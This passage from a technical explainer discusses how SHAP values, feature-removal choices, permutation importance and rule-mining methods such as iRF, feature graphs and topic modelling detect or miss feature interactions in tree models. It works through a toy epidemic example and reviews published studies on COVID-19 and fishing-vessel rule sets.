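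The earlier figure of 45–57%, the share of pairs with nearly equal SHAP values but different labels, comes from random forests fitted to four real datasets covering insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bike rentals. Each item in a pair was one feature in one prediction, so a pair could be the same feature in two predictions. Oh kept only the 812 of 3,360 items that were active and had stable labels, which gave 3,993 such pairs. Even when both items were the same feature, 36% of pairs had different labels. For two wines, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its effect was standalone in one and amplified in the other.

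These percentages apply only to features with clear effects. In a separate check, Oh tested how well other scores predict the label. SHAP values alone predicted it correctly for 37% of items, worse than always guessing the most common label (47%). Adding the main effects and interaction values raised this to 76%. But a classifier also needed the combined score of the other features to tell redundant items from gated ones. Including that score raised its accuracy from 66% to 96%.

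A label describes how a feature interacts with all the others combined, so it does not show which feature is involved. Oh used both labels and pair scores on a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges. Smoking by itself raised the predicted charge by about $18,800 on average for the smokers examined. The interaction added about $7,200 for smokers with a body-mass index (BMI) of 30 or more and subtracted about $8,800 for those below 30. The pair scores showed that smoking interacted most strongly with BMI, with an average interaction of $3,464, compared with $899 for the next strongest pair. Together, the labels and pair scores suggest a joint condition, "smoker AND BMI of at least 30", that neither provides alone. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand or anticipate a model's predictions.

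## Correlated features and rare combinations

So far, severity and mobility have been independent. In a real epidemic they rarely are, because governments restrict travel when an outbreak gets worse. Now suppose mobility is low in every province with high severity. Severity is still high in 20% of cases, and mobility is still low in 50%.

| Severity | Mobility | Share before | Share now | "Severity high AND mobility low" | "Severity high" |
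|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 10% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| High | Not low | 10% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Not high | Low | 40% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Not high | Not low | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The average output rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The two rules in the table now differ only for a combination that never occurs, so they are equally accurate on any dataset of this kind, however large. The first rule has an interaction contrast of 1 and the second has a contrast of 0, but the data include only three of the four combinations required to calculate the contrast. A sum of separate effects can match the outputs for any three combinations exactly, so a learner can always fit such data without an interaction.

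A hard-hit province that lifts its travel restrictions would fall in the missing row. We can still use either rule to predict what would happen there, but we have no cases to check the prediction against.

### Two ways to remove a feature

When features depend on each other, there are two ways to choose values for the features that a Shapley calculation has not yet revealed:

- Independent removal, also called marginal or interventional, draws them from all rows, whatever the known features are.
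- Conditional removal, also called observational, draws them only from rows that match the known features.

For a province with high severity and low mobility, the joint rule has these average outputs:

| Known features | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Severity is high | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mobility is low | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we know only that severity is high, independent removal makes mobility low half the time, which gives 0.5. Conditional removal always makes mobility low, because it is low in every high-severity row. If we know only that mobility is low, independent removal makes severity high 20% of the time, its rate across all rows, while conditional removal makes it high 40% of the time, its rate among low-mobility rows.

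With independent removal:

1. Severity adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if we reveal it first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if we reveal it second. Its Shapley value is 0.55.
2. Mobility adds 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 second. Its Shapley value is 0.25.
3. The interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.5.

With conditional removal:

1. Severity adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 first and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 second. Its Shapley value is 0.7.
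2. Mobility adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 first and 1 − 1 = 0 second. Its Shapley value is 0.1.
3. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2.

The same calculation for the rule "severity high" shows what each version can detect:

| Rule | Removal | Severity | Mobility | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity high AND mobility low | Independent | 0.55 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Severity high | Independent | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
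| Severity high AND mobility low | Conditional | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Severity high | Conditional | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Independent removal distinguishes the rules only by evaluating them on the combination missing from the data. Conditional removal uses only combinations that occur in the data, where the rules agree, so it cannot distinguish them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that independent removal measures how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to take another value, while conditional removal measures how the expected prediction changes when we observe the feature's value. Mobility gets 0.1 in the last row, although the rule ignores it, because low mobility makes high severity more likely.

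Software may instead use Tree SHAP's method of weighting branches, which can give a third answer. Suppose a tree splits on mobility first and then, where mobility is low, on severity. Its average output is 0.5 if we know only severity and 0.4 if we know only mobility, so the Shapley values are 0.45 for severity and 0.35 for mobility, and the interaction is +0.3. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases offer this method but use independent removal by default.

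### Interaction or redundancy

The interaction is −0.2, even though the rule requires both conditions, because the features carry overlapping information. Severity adds 0.8 to the expected output if we know nothing else, but only 0.6 if we already know that mobility is low.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, separate synergy from redundancy by checking whether the interaction term tends to rise or fall as the output rises. In the running example, the term is −0.2 in the two rows with low mobility and +0.2 in the row where neither condition holds. Its covariance with the output is −0.04, which indicates redundancy. Shapley values divide both kinds of interaction in the same way, so they cannot show which is present.

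Enouen and Liu suggest that users can generally trust a model's SHAP explanations if an additive model predicts as accurately as the original. The running example passes this test, since "severity high" is additive and matches the joint rule on every row, but the explanations still don't show whether the model needs low mobility. The test also doesn't detect redundancy, because even the additive rule has an interaction term of −0.2 under conditional removal.

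König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, measure the effects of interaction and dependence separately. Their method, DIP, takes the outcome variance that the features explain together and subtracts what each explains alone. If the outcome equals the rule's output, its variance is 0.16. Severity alone explains all of it and mobility alone explains 0.04, so the difference is −0.04. DIP then fits the best additive model and counts whatever that model misses as interaction. Here the additive model misses nothing, so the whole −0.04 comes from dependence. When severity and mobility were independent, the difference was +0.04, all from interaction.

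The two effects can also cancel. König and colleagues give the example x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, where the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it, just as in a sum of two independent features. Comparing the accuracy of models with and without each feature would therefore miss a strong interaction.

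Another approach is to extend functional ANOVA to dependent features. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for features with a limited number of categories. It proves that the split into main effects and interactions is unique if every combination occurs. Otherwise several splits fit, and the paper favours the simplest. For the running example this is 0.2 + (s − 0.2), which gives severity 0.8 and leaves nothing for mobility or the interaction. That is a reasonable summary of the data, but it hides that the joint rule would respond to a change in mobility.

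The corresponding theory for continuous features rules out empty combinations by assumption. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) requires the data's density to stay above some positive minimum throughout a box-shaped region.

### Predictions for combinations that never occur

Shuffling mobility creates the missing combination in 10% of rows. The joint rule changes its prediction in all of these rows and nowhere else, so mobility's permutation importance of 10% comes entirely from cases that cannot happen.

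A fitted model's output for such cases can be arbitrary. In a random forest, each split may consider only some of the features. If a tree can use severity for its first split, that split separates the classes and the tree stops, which gives the rule "severity high". If it can only use mobility for its first split, it must then split on severity, which gives the joint rule. If the forest has equal numbers of each kind of tree, it outputs 0.5 for the missing combination and has a contrast of 0.5. A different random seed could change the contrast without changing the accuracy.

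*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) demonstrates the effect with an outcome equal to x₁ plus noise and a second feature, x₂, that is strongly correlated with x₁ but doesn't affect the outcome. Shuffling moves cases far from the training data. Each tree in the forest then predicts the average of training cases that may be close in x₁ or only in x₂, so the forest's predictions vary with x₂, and x₂'s importance is too high. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data disagreed with each other much more in these regions.

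The paper recommends measures that avoid such cases:

- Draw the feature's new values from their distribution given the other features.
- Remove the feature, fit a new model and compare the accuracy.
- Shuffle the feature, fit a new model and compare the accuracy.

In the running example, all three give mobility an importance of 0. But two nearly identical features can both score close to 0, because each makes up for the loss of the other. The paper's most reliable diagnostic is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then refit the model.

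The choice of measure also affects feature rankings on real data. In a 14-feature model of hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when the model was refitted after shuffling. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes alternatives, including knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. It reports that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

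### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent removal is correct in principle. SHAP's original theory used conditional averages, which they reject, and its software used independent ones as an approximation. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, and that we can change one input in the software without changing the others, even if the features affect each other in the world. Conditional removal can also credit a feature that the model ignores. In their example, the model outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. If the two features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, x₂ gets a Shapley value of 0.25 or −0.25.

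The argument depends on whether changing mobility means changing the number the program receives, which is easy, or changing actual travel in a province, which may also affect the outbreak. Sivill and Flach describe the opposing view that if one feature causes another, an explanation that gives the cause no credit could mislead people who use it to decide what to change.

Conditional scores also have a drawback, which is that they depend on which features we list. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₃, each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and we explain an input where every feature is 1. If x₁ and x₃ are independent, they get 0.5 each. If we add x₂, an exact copy of x₃ that the model does not use, x₃ drops to 0.25 and x₂ gets the other 0.25. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls such credit for unused proxies undesirable.

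Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They tested this in two settings:

- **Loans.** They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with rankings from independent removal.
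- **Genes.** They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, conditional removal recovered more of the 40.

The loan test favours independent removal because it changes one input while holding the others fixed, which is what that version measures. In the gene test, independent removal did about as well as the conditional calculation when applied to a linear model that spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Both tests used linear models, so neither shows which version is better for joint rules.

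Credit for unused features can be useful. Chen and colleagues excluded body-mass index from a model of mortality, but conditional removal still gave it credit because it was correlated with other features. They suggest using this effect to detect models that rely indirectly on a sensitive feature, such as one a lender has deliberately left out.

For a joint rule, independent removal is better for checking what the model requires, though some of its evaluations may be unrealistic. Conditional removal is better for finding out what we can learn about the outcome from the features, but it is harder to carry out because few rows match a case on many features at once. Oh proposes an approximate version that draws from the training rows closest to the case on the two features most correlated with the removed one.

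Sivill and Flach's grouping method partly avoids the choice. It groups severity and mobility together with either kind of removal, because neither +0.5 nor −0.2 is zero. The group's score is 0.8 in both cases.

### Why rare combinations make rules unstable

Rare combinations are a more common problem than empty ones. Suppose that severity is still high in 20% of provinces and mobility is still low in 50%, but 1% of provinces now have high severity without low mobility. The data then contain only a little evidence about the contrast.

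For two yes/no features, the interaction contributes C²/R to the output's variance once main effects are separated out. Here C is the contrast and R is the sum of 1/p over the four combinations, where p is each combination's share of the data. A rare combination makes R large, so the contribution is small. If we estimate C from the average outcomes of the four groups, its standard error is σ√(R/n), where n is the number of rows and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. The table assumes a contrast of 1 and 1,000 rows.

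| Share with high severity, mobility not low | R | Variance from the interaction | Standard error of the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent features) | 25 | 0.040 | 0.16σ |
| 1% | 111 | 0.009 | 0.33σ |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 0.001 | 1.01σ |

As the combination becomes rarer, the learner gains less accuracy from including the second condition and has less evidence that the condition matters. The last row has only one such province, so a single unusual outcome there could decide which rule the learner chooses.

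Searching through many rules makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 candidate rules each cover five cases, and the outcomes are coin tosses. About 31 rules will have only positive outcomes by luck. A learner that looks for accurate rules will find these first. Long rules are especially vulnerable because each extra condition usually leaves fewer cases.

### Checks that help

The simplest check is to count the cases in every combination of a rule's conditions, including those where one condition fails. The rule "severity high AND mobility low" covers 20% of the data, but no provinces have high severity and normal mobility, so the data can't show whether the mobility condition matters when severity is high.

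Ferrere and colleagues note that a combination missing from a dataset may be impossible or may be too rare to appear in a finite sample. A combination that makes up 0.1% of cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 rows. If a law closes borders whenever severity is high, high severity with open borders will never appear, but if governments usually choose to close them, it may appear with more data.

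As a second check, we refit the model a few hundred times, each time on a sample drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset. A rule that appears in most of the refits does not depend on a handful of rows. The table shows why small groups fail this test and how little a perfect record on a few independent cases proves.

| Cases in the group | Chance that a resample has none of them | Highest plausible error rate after no errors |
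|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 3 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 26% |
| 50 | Practically 0 | 6% |

The last column gives a 95% upper limit on the true error rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%.

Resampling can mislead in two ways. If a combination is absent from the data, it is also absent from every resample. A greedy tree learner would then choose "severity high" every time, but this stability would reflect only the learner's bias toward the shorter rule. Correlated features can also make a stable pattern look unstable, because refits switch between rules that cover nearly the same cases. It therefore helps to compare which rows the rules cover as well as how they are written.

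*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) found similar switching in models that were fitted to gene data and were not rule-based. Equally accurate models gave different explanations. Replacing the genes with 50 or 100 uncorrelated combinations of them made the explanations almost identical and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. This points to correlation as the cause, but the paper does not present it as decisive evidence because the replacement changed the features as well as their correlation.

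The third check is to test the rule on data that wasn't used to find it. Most of the 31 lucky rules would fail, since they would be right only about half the time on new cases. But the test data must include enough cases of the relevant combinations. A held-out random fifth of the same provinces would have the same gap, so both versions of the severity rule would pass. To tell them apart, we need provinces where severity was high and travel continued, perhaps from another country or an earlier wave. Until we have such cases, the rule should carry a note that its mobility condition is untested.

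## Finding recurring combinations in large rule sets

A random forest with 100 trees can contain thousands of rules, too many to read one by one, and testing every possible group of features is also impractical. A better approach is to look for features or conditions that repeatedly appear together in the rules. These combinations are only candidate interactions, because two conditions can share a rule without interacting.

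### Iterative random forests

If several features act jointly, many paths in a forest should test all of them. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, use this idea in a method called iRF, which has three stages:

1. **Reweighting.** The first forest treats all features equally when it draws candidates for each split. iRF measures each feature's Gini importance in this forest, then grows a new forest in which important features are more likely to be candidates. It repeats this a few times.
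2. **Intersecting paths.** For every case and every tree in the last forest, iRF lists the features on the path that the case follows. It picks a random list that ends in the class of interest, deletes every feature that is missing from a second random list, then from a third, and so on. Any features left after about five lists form a candidate combination. iRF runs 500 such searches.
3. **Stability scores.** iRF regrows the last forest and repeats the second stage on 10 to 30 bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the data drawn with replacement. A combination's stability score is the share of samples in which it turns up.

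The second stage is fast because rare combinations disappear quickly. A combination on 80% of the paths has a 33% chance of being on all of five randomly chosen paths, while one on 20% of the paths has a 0.03% chance. The amount of computation also doesn't depend on how many features the combination has. By contrast, *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions* describes an earlier genetic method that treats every path as a candidate and limits the number of candidates by allowing at most five gene variants per combination by default.

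In the running example, every path that predicts 1 tests both severity and mobility, so the pair remains in every intersection of those paths. Paths that predict 0 often test only one of them, because one unmet condition is enough to predict 0. The combinations we find therefore depend on which class we search.

Basu and colleagues simulated outcomes with AND, OR and XOR rules, using 50 to 2,500 features and sometimes flipping up to 30% of the labels. In many settings, the most stable combination was the full set of features in the rule, up to eight. Forests without reweighting rarely recovered more than two features together, although they generally predicted about as well. Reweighting seems to help by placing important features near the top of the trees. Features that matter only in combination with them then become useful further down.

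### Results from fruit flies

Basu and colleagues used iRF to predict which of 7,809 DNA sequences were active enhancers in fruit-fly embryos. Active enhancers help switch genes on. The features were how strongly 23 proteins called transcription factors bind to each sequence, along with 13 chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA.

Twenty pairs of transcription factors had stability scores above 0.5, and earlier research had reported physical interactions for 80% of these pairs. This is encouraging, but these proteins are well studied, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the share of randomly chosen pairs that also appear in the literature.

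The evidence for one three-way pattern, among the proteins Zelda, Giant and Krüppel, is more convincing because it includes outcomes for held-out sequences. The three had a joint stability score of 0.7. When Krüppel binding was below its median, fewer than 10% of sequences were active, whatever the levels of the other two. When Krüppel binding was above its median, up to 60% were active if both Zelda and Giant were strongly bound. So the effect of Zelda and Giant depends on Krüppel, as in a rule with three conditions.

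After five rounds of reweighting, nine three-way combinations had stability scores above 0.5, compared with none in the first round. Predictive performance was the same in every round. We therefore can't use accuracy to judge whether a forest's paths reveal its joint patterns.

In a second dataset, on how human cells edit RNA, iRF found a combination of six features in half of the bootstrap samples and five of those features together in every sample. A combination cannot have more features than the longest path in the trees, and tree depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. For the 3,912 training sequences in the fruit-fly study, this suggests a limit of around 12 features.

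Basu and colleagues acknowledge that iRF does not distinguish additive effects from non-additive ones. Later users have treated the combinations it finds as candidates for further study. For example, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* used a version of iRF to search 1,405 gene variants for combinations related to heart mass, then investigated the ones it found.

### When the search is guaranteed to work

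Behr, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests*, prove that a simpler version of this search can find the right combinations. They assume that the expected outcome is a constant plus a weighted sum of rules, each with one or more threshold conditions.

Depth-weighted prevalence measures how often a set of conditions appears together on random paths through decision trees. Each path starts at the top of a randomly chosen tree and follows either branch with equal probability at each split. The prevalence is the probability that the path includes every condition in the set. Splits that barely reduce the variance don't count.

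A set of k conditions can't have a prevalence above 1/2ᵏ, because k coin flips must each lead down the right branch. Behr and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a set reaches this limit only if it is a complete interaction or a union of complete interactions. They also count a separate effect of one feature as a complete interaction.

The following table compares the running example with the sum s + m, assuming half the trees split on severity first and the other half on mobility first.

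| Conditions | Limit | Joint rule, sm | Sum, s + m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity high | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Mobility low | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Severity high, mobility low | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Severity high, mobility not low | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Under the joint rule, only the correct pair of conditions reaches its limit. "Severity high" does not reach its limit because trees that split on mobility first stop at "mobility not low" without testing severity. Under the sum, every path tests both features, so each single condition also reaches its limit, which shows that the pair is a union of two separate effects. Counting shared rules would not distinguish the two models, since both have joint rules.

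The result depends on trees considering a random selection of features at each split. If every split in the running example considered all features, severity would always come first because it reduces the variance more. "Severity high" would then reach 0.5 and look like a separate effect. If the trees consider too few features, they may run out of cases before reaching the relevant features. Behr and colleagues therefore require the number of features considered at each split to be a roughly constant share of the total.

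The proof also relies on several other assumptions:

- The features are independent.
- No two interactions share a feature.
- Only a small, fixed number of features affect the outcome, though there may be many irrelevant ones.
- The trees are deep and reasonably balanced, and each uses the full dataset instead of a bootstrap sample.

Interactions that share features are a problem because the same model can be written as different sets of rules. For example, a model that outputs 1 when two conditions both hold or both fail can be written as the sum of two rules, one for each of those cases, or as 1 minus two rules for the cases where only one condition holds. The two versions contain different combinations, so neither gives the only correct list.

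Many real datasets break the first two assumptions. Disease levels in neighbouring weeks, for example, are strongly correlated, and several interactions may involve the same week. Behr and colleagues report that, in simulations, the search can still work if correlations are weak enough.

The guarantee also applies only to LSSFind, an algorithm that returns every set of conditions whose prevalence is close to the limit, and not to iRF itself. iRF's repeated reweighting is more practical than choosing a fixed cut-off for weak splits, but harder to analyse. Even LSSFind requires far more than 2ᵏ cases and trees to find a combination of k conditions, which makes long combinations hard to detect.

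### Feature graphs

Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, summarise a rule set as a network. Each node is a feature, and an edge between two features is heavier if they contribute to the same rules. The weight of the edge between features i and j is

a_ij = 1 − Π (1 − p_i × p_j × q)

where the product runs over all rules. For each rule, q is the relevance of the rule, and p_i and p_j are the relevance of the two features within it. The calculation uses two quantities: coverage, the share of cases in the predicted class that the rule matches, and error, the share of all other cases that it matches. Then:

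- q is the coverage times (1 − error).
- p is the increase in error when we delete the feature's conditions, times the coverage.

One strong shared rule is enough to produce a heavy edge, because the formula multiplies across rules instead of averaging them.

The running example has one rule for output 1. It matches all the right cases and no others, so q is 1. Deleting the severity condition leaves "mobility low", which matches 40 of every 90 cases with output 0, so severity has a relevance of 0.44. Deleting the mobility condition leaves "severity high", which matches 10 of the 90, so mobility has a relevance of 0.11. The edge between them is 0.44 × 0.11 = 0.05. The same formula also gives each feature an edge to itself. After rescaling so that all entries add up to 100, the weights are:

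| | Severity | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | 64 | 16 |
| **Mobility** | 16 | 4 |

The row totals of 80 and 20 are the features' importance scores. The heaviest entry is severity's edge to itself, even though no rule in the model uses severity alone. A heavy self-edge therefore doesn't prove that a feature works independently.

Sirocchi and Verda tested the graphs on two main kinds of synthetic data. In the first, the outcome was 1 if at least one relevant feature fell within a given interval. In the second, it was 1 if most relevant features exceeded a threshold. Decision trees produced heavy self-edges for the first kind and heavy edges between features for the second. Gini importance identified the relevant features in both but didn't distinguish between the two kinds.

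They describe the features in the first kind as independently predictive. But "at least one" is an OR, which also has an interaction. The graphs distinguish features that are sufficient alone from features that need others, which is useful but doesn't test additivity.

### Feature graphs on medical data and benchmarks

Sirocchi and Verda compared rule sets from four learning methods, including a decision tree and rules extracted from a neural network, on a well-known diabetes dataset with 768 patients. Glucose was the most important feature in all four, but the features most strongly linked to it varied. The decision tree and the neural network's rules had heavy edges from glucose to age and body-mass index, while the other two methods also linked glucose to the number of pregnancies. Since all four methods learned from the same patients, an edge describes how a particular rule set uses the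 features and may not describe how diabetes develops.

The graphs can also show the rules for one class at a time. In a dataset of 106 breast tissue samples with nine electrical measurements, the rules for fatty tissue needed only one measurement. The rules for two types of benign tissue, which are hard to tell apart even under a microscope, used nearly all nine. These patterns are plausible, but with six classes there are only about 18 samples per class.

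Sirocchi and Verda then compared their importance scores with three common alternatives on 15 datasets. They trained decision trees on the top five features from each ranking and checked how consistent each ranking was across splits of the data. The table shows their results averaged over the datasets.

| Ranking method | Accuracy with five features | Rank correlation between splits |
|---|---|---|
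| Permutation importance | 78.7% | 0.42 |
| Feature graph | 78.5% | 0.56 |
| Gini importance | 78.2% | 0.56 |
| SHAP | 78.1% | 0.55 |

They conclude that their score is the most robust because it gave the most consistent ranking on 8 of the 15 datasets. On average, however, it was no more consistent than Gini importance, and the differences in accuracy are small. More importantly, the comparison tests only single-feature scores, so it provides no evidence about whether the edges identify the right pairs.

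### Pattern mining and topic modelling

Pattern mining treats each rule as a list of conditions, rather than whole features, and reports every combination of conditions that appears in more than a chosen number of rules. A combination can't be more common than any of its parts, so the search can discard a rare condition along with every combination that contains it. Behr and colleagues used a pattern-mining algorithm called FP-growth to search forest paths efficiently.

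Pattern mining is more informative when it compares classes. Andrienko and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts the potency of chemical compounds. They found combinations of substructures that were common in rules for high potency but rare or absent in rules for low potency.

Andrienko and colleagues also use topic modelling, a technique that usually looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They believe they are the first to apply it to the rules of a machine-learning model. The procedure is as follows:

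1. Divide each feature's range into a few intervals, so that the rules' conditions are spread roughly evenly across them.
2. Replace each condition with a code for the intervals it overlaps. With four intervals, a condition that covers the lower two becomes 1100.
3. Treat each rule as a short document whose words are these coded conditions.
4. Approximate the table of rules and codes by multiplying two smaller tables with no negative entries. One gives the weight of each code in each topic, and the other gives the weight of each topic in each rule.
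5. Repeat with different numbers of topics and choose one that leaves few rules with only weak links to every topic.

Pattern mining and topic modelling can group the same conditions differently. Suppose 30 rules contain conditions A and B, another 30 contain A and C, another 30 contain B and C, and no rule contains all three. With a threshold of 20 rules, pattern mining finds the three pairs but no triple. Topic modelling can still put A, B and C into one topic.

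The topic may reveal a real theme, such as high incidence over several weeks. It could also lead someone to believe the model has a three-condition rule when it doesn't. Pattern mining is safer for finding exact combinations, as Andrienko and colleagues themselves advise.

Topics also depend on choices made in the analysis, such as the number of topics. Asking for three in this example may split the group into pairs or even single conditions. The coding also loses information, because the technique treats 0011 and 0111 as unrelated words even though the intervals they describe overlap.

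### A COVID-19 model for Spain

Andrienko and colleagues combined these techniques with interactive charts in a system called RuleSense. They used it to examine a random forest that predicts COVID-19 levels in 52 Spanish provinces between April 2020 and May 2021.

*Developing Human-centric Machine Learning Models for Temporal Data* describes an earlier model of the same epidemic and explains how the data were converted to levels from 1 to 4. Disease levels reflect new cases per 100,000 people. Mobility levels reflect trips within a province compared with the period before the pandemic, with 4 being close to normal. In the first wave, changes in mobility seemed to affect cases after 14 to 35 days, and changes in cases seemed to affect mobility after 7 to 14 days. These delays led to a six-week window.

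Each case in the RuleSense model is a period of 1 to 21 weeks during which a province stayed at one disease level. The forest predicts that level from 12 features:

| Feature | Weeks before the period | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Disease level | 6 to 2 | 5 |
| Mobility level | 6 to 1 | 6 |
| Days since the pandemic began | – | 1 |

The model leaves out the disease level in the final week because mobility policies take time to respond to case numbers. It also leaves out data from before April 2020, when high incidence and a strict lockdown made the first wave unusual.

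The forest classified 428 of 468 labelled cases correctly (91.45%). The earlier model reached 86% in cross-validation but excluded the islands, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The researchers extracted 7,173 rules and cut them to 4,097 by removing contradictions and subsumed rules. In a contradiction, one rule's conditions are a more general version of another's, but the predictions differ. A subsumed rule makes the same prediction as a more general rule.

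Together, these steps removed 43% of the rules. Similar cleaning of another forest, which classifies the movements of fishing vessels, removed only 4% and slightly improved accuracy. The researchers don't report the accuracy of the COVID-19 rules after cleaning.

### High incidence and high mobility

Andrienko and colleagues placed rules with similar conditions close together on a map and selected groups of them. One group predicted disease level 4, the highest. Its rules applied mostly from August 2020 onwards and combined a high recent disease level, such as level 3 two weeks earlier, with high mobility. Rules that predicted level 2 in the same period often involved lower mobility.

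This looks like a joint effect, in which high mobility makes a bad outbreak worse, but time is a possible confounder. All but 784 of the 4,097 rules use the number of days since the pandemic began, and the predictions changed greatly over that time, with rules for level 1 dominating from April to June 2020 and rules for level 4 from mid-September to January. Mobility probably plays some part, because mobility patterns were more distinct among the 784 rules without a time condition, especially for level 2.

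In the rule set, 97.5% of rules have at least one mobility condition, and only 101 have none. That share is close to what chance would produce, because half of the 12 features describe mobility. A rule with four features chosen at random would include at least one mobility feature 97% of the time.

The researchers grouped rules by their mobility conditions alone, looking at high mobility in the last week, low mobility after a higher starting point, and raised mobility in two separate weeks. None of these patterns was clearly associated with one predicted level. The researchers conclude that mobility is secondary to recent disease levels and that its role depends on the stage of the pandemic.

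A feature can have mixed predictions because it has little effect or because it is part of a joint rule. In the running example, low mobility occurs with both outputs, yet it is essential when severity is high. The mixed predictions therefore show that mobility alone doesn't determine the level, but they don't show how much it matters in combination.

The topics suggest only a weak connection between mobility and disease. Most of the ten topics grouped disease levels with other disease levels, such as five weeks at level 4 or a rise followed by a slight fall. One combined several weeks at disease level 4 with mobility levels, but those varied. Another contained a drop in mobility to the lowest level, and its rules predicted every level, though level 2 was the most common. Similar disease histories also led to both rises and falls.

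### The epidemiologist's diagnosis

An epidemiologist familiar with the pandemic in Spain reviewed these results with the researchers in a 90-minute online session. The epidemiologist agreed that the rules reflected the main phases of the pandemic and that disease history predicted the next level better than mobility within a province did. The epidemiologist thought mobility within a province mattered most during the strict initial lockdown.

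The main criticism was that the model didn't capture trends. It treated weekly disease levels as separate features, and its rules relied on stable levels instead of how fast incidence was changing. The expert suggested adding the slope of incidence as a feature.

This diagnosis seems slightly too strong, since several topics did contain rising or falling levels. A joint rule can express a rise as "level 1 six weeks ago AND level 3 two weeks ago". But each combination of starting and finishing levels needs its own rule, while a slope feature could express all of them with one condition. Adding the feature might make the rules shorter as well as more accurate.

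The expert also thought mobility looked weak because the model ignored travel between provinces. The original data included these trips, so this explanation could be tested. Without that test, we can't tell whether mobility is unimportant or the model measures the wrong kind of travel.

### Criticisms from machine-learning experts

Four machine-learning experts evaluated RuleSense using the fishing-vessel model. They generally found it useful for checking whether a model relies on sensible features and value ranges, but they raised several problems:

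- **Votes.** One expert pointed out that RuleSense treats rules in isolation, while a forest combines the votes of many trees. The same expert warned that removing subsumed rules could alter the balance of votes.
- **Artefacts.** Two experts warned that the map of similar rules and the topics can introduce patterns of their own. One also found the map too complex to show a clear structure.
- **Difficulty.** Some experts struggled with topic modelling and needed long explanations. The epidemiologist found it hard too.
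- **Missing data.** Without tracing rules back to actual cases, explanations of why a rule excludes certain values are speculative.
- **Unusual cases.** The rules reveal little about how the model will handle cases unlike any it has seen.

The first criticism is the most important for joint rules, because the prediction depends on all the rules that apply to a case. In the vessel model, for example, Andrienko and colleagues found 144 rules that predicted a vessel was entering or leaving port without using its distance from port. Removing them did not reduce accuracy on 4,798 test cases. These rules look clearly wrong on their own, but they were either outvoted by other rules or made little difference to the test cases.

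The evaluation is limited. The machine-learning experts reviewed slides instead of using the system freely, and the study did not compare RuleSense with another method. It shows that experts can form useful hypotheses with help from the system's developers, but not how often those hypotheses are correct.

### Frequent features with low SHAP values

In *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2025) compared how often each feature appeared in the rules with its effect on predictions for the vessel data. Their forest had 100 trees and used nine features describing speed, route shape and distance from port. It distinguished four activities: moving forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, and anchoring.

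For each activity, the number of rules that used a feature was compared with the feature's average SHAP value over the cases predicted to be that activity. The minimum distance from port appeared in many rules for forward movement but had a low SHAP value. The curvature of the route appeared in many rules and also had a high SHAP value, since a vessel moving forward follows a fairly straight path.

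The rules for entering or leaving port also favoured low curvature, in a pattern much like the one for forward movement. But according to SHAP, curvature had little effect on predictions of entering or leaving port. The rules alone would have made curvature seem important for both activities.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest that distance from port helps narrow down the cases but isn't central to the final decision. Alternatively, the condition may be necessary but nearly always true, and so get little Shapley credit. A low SHAP value therefore doesn't make the condition safe to ignore for a vessel close to port.

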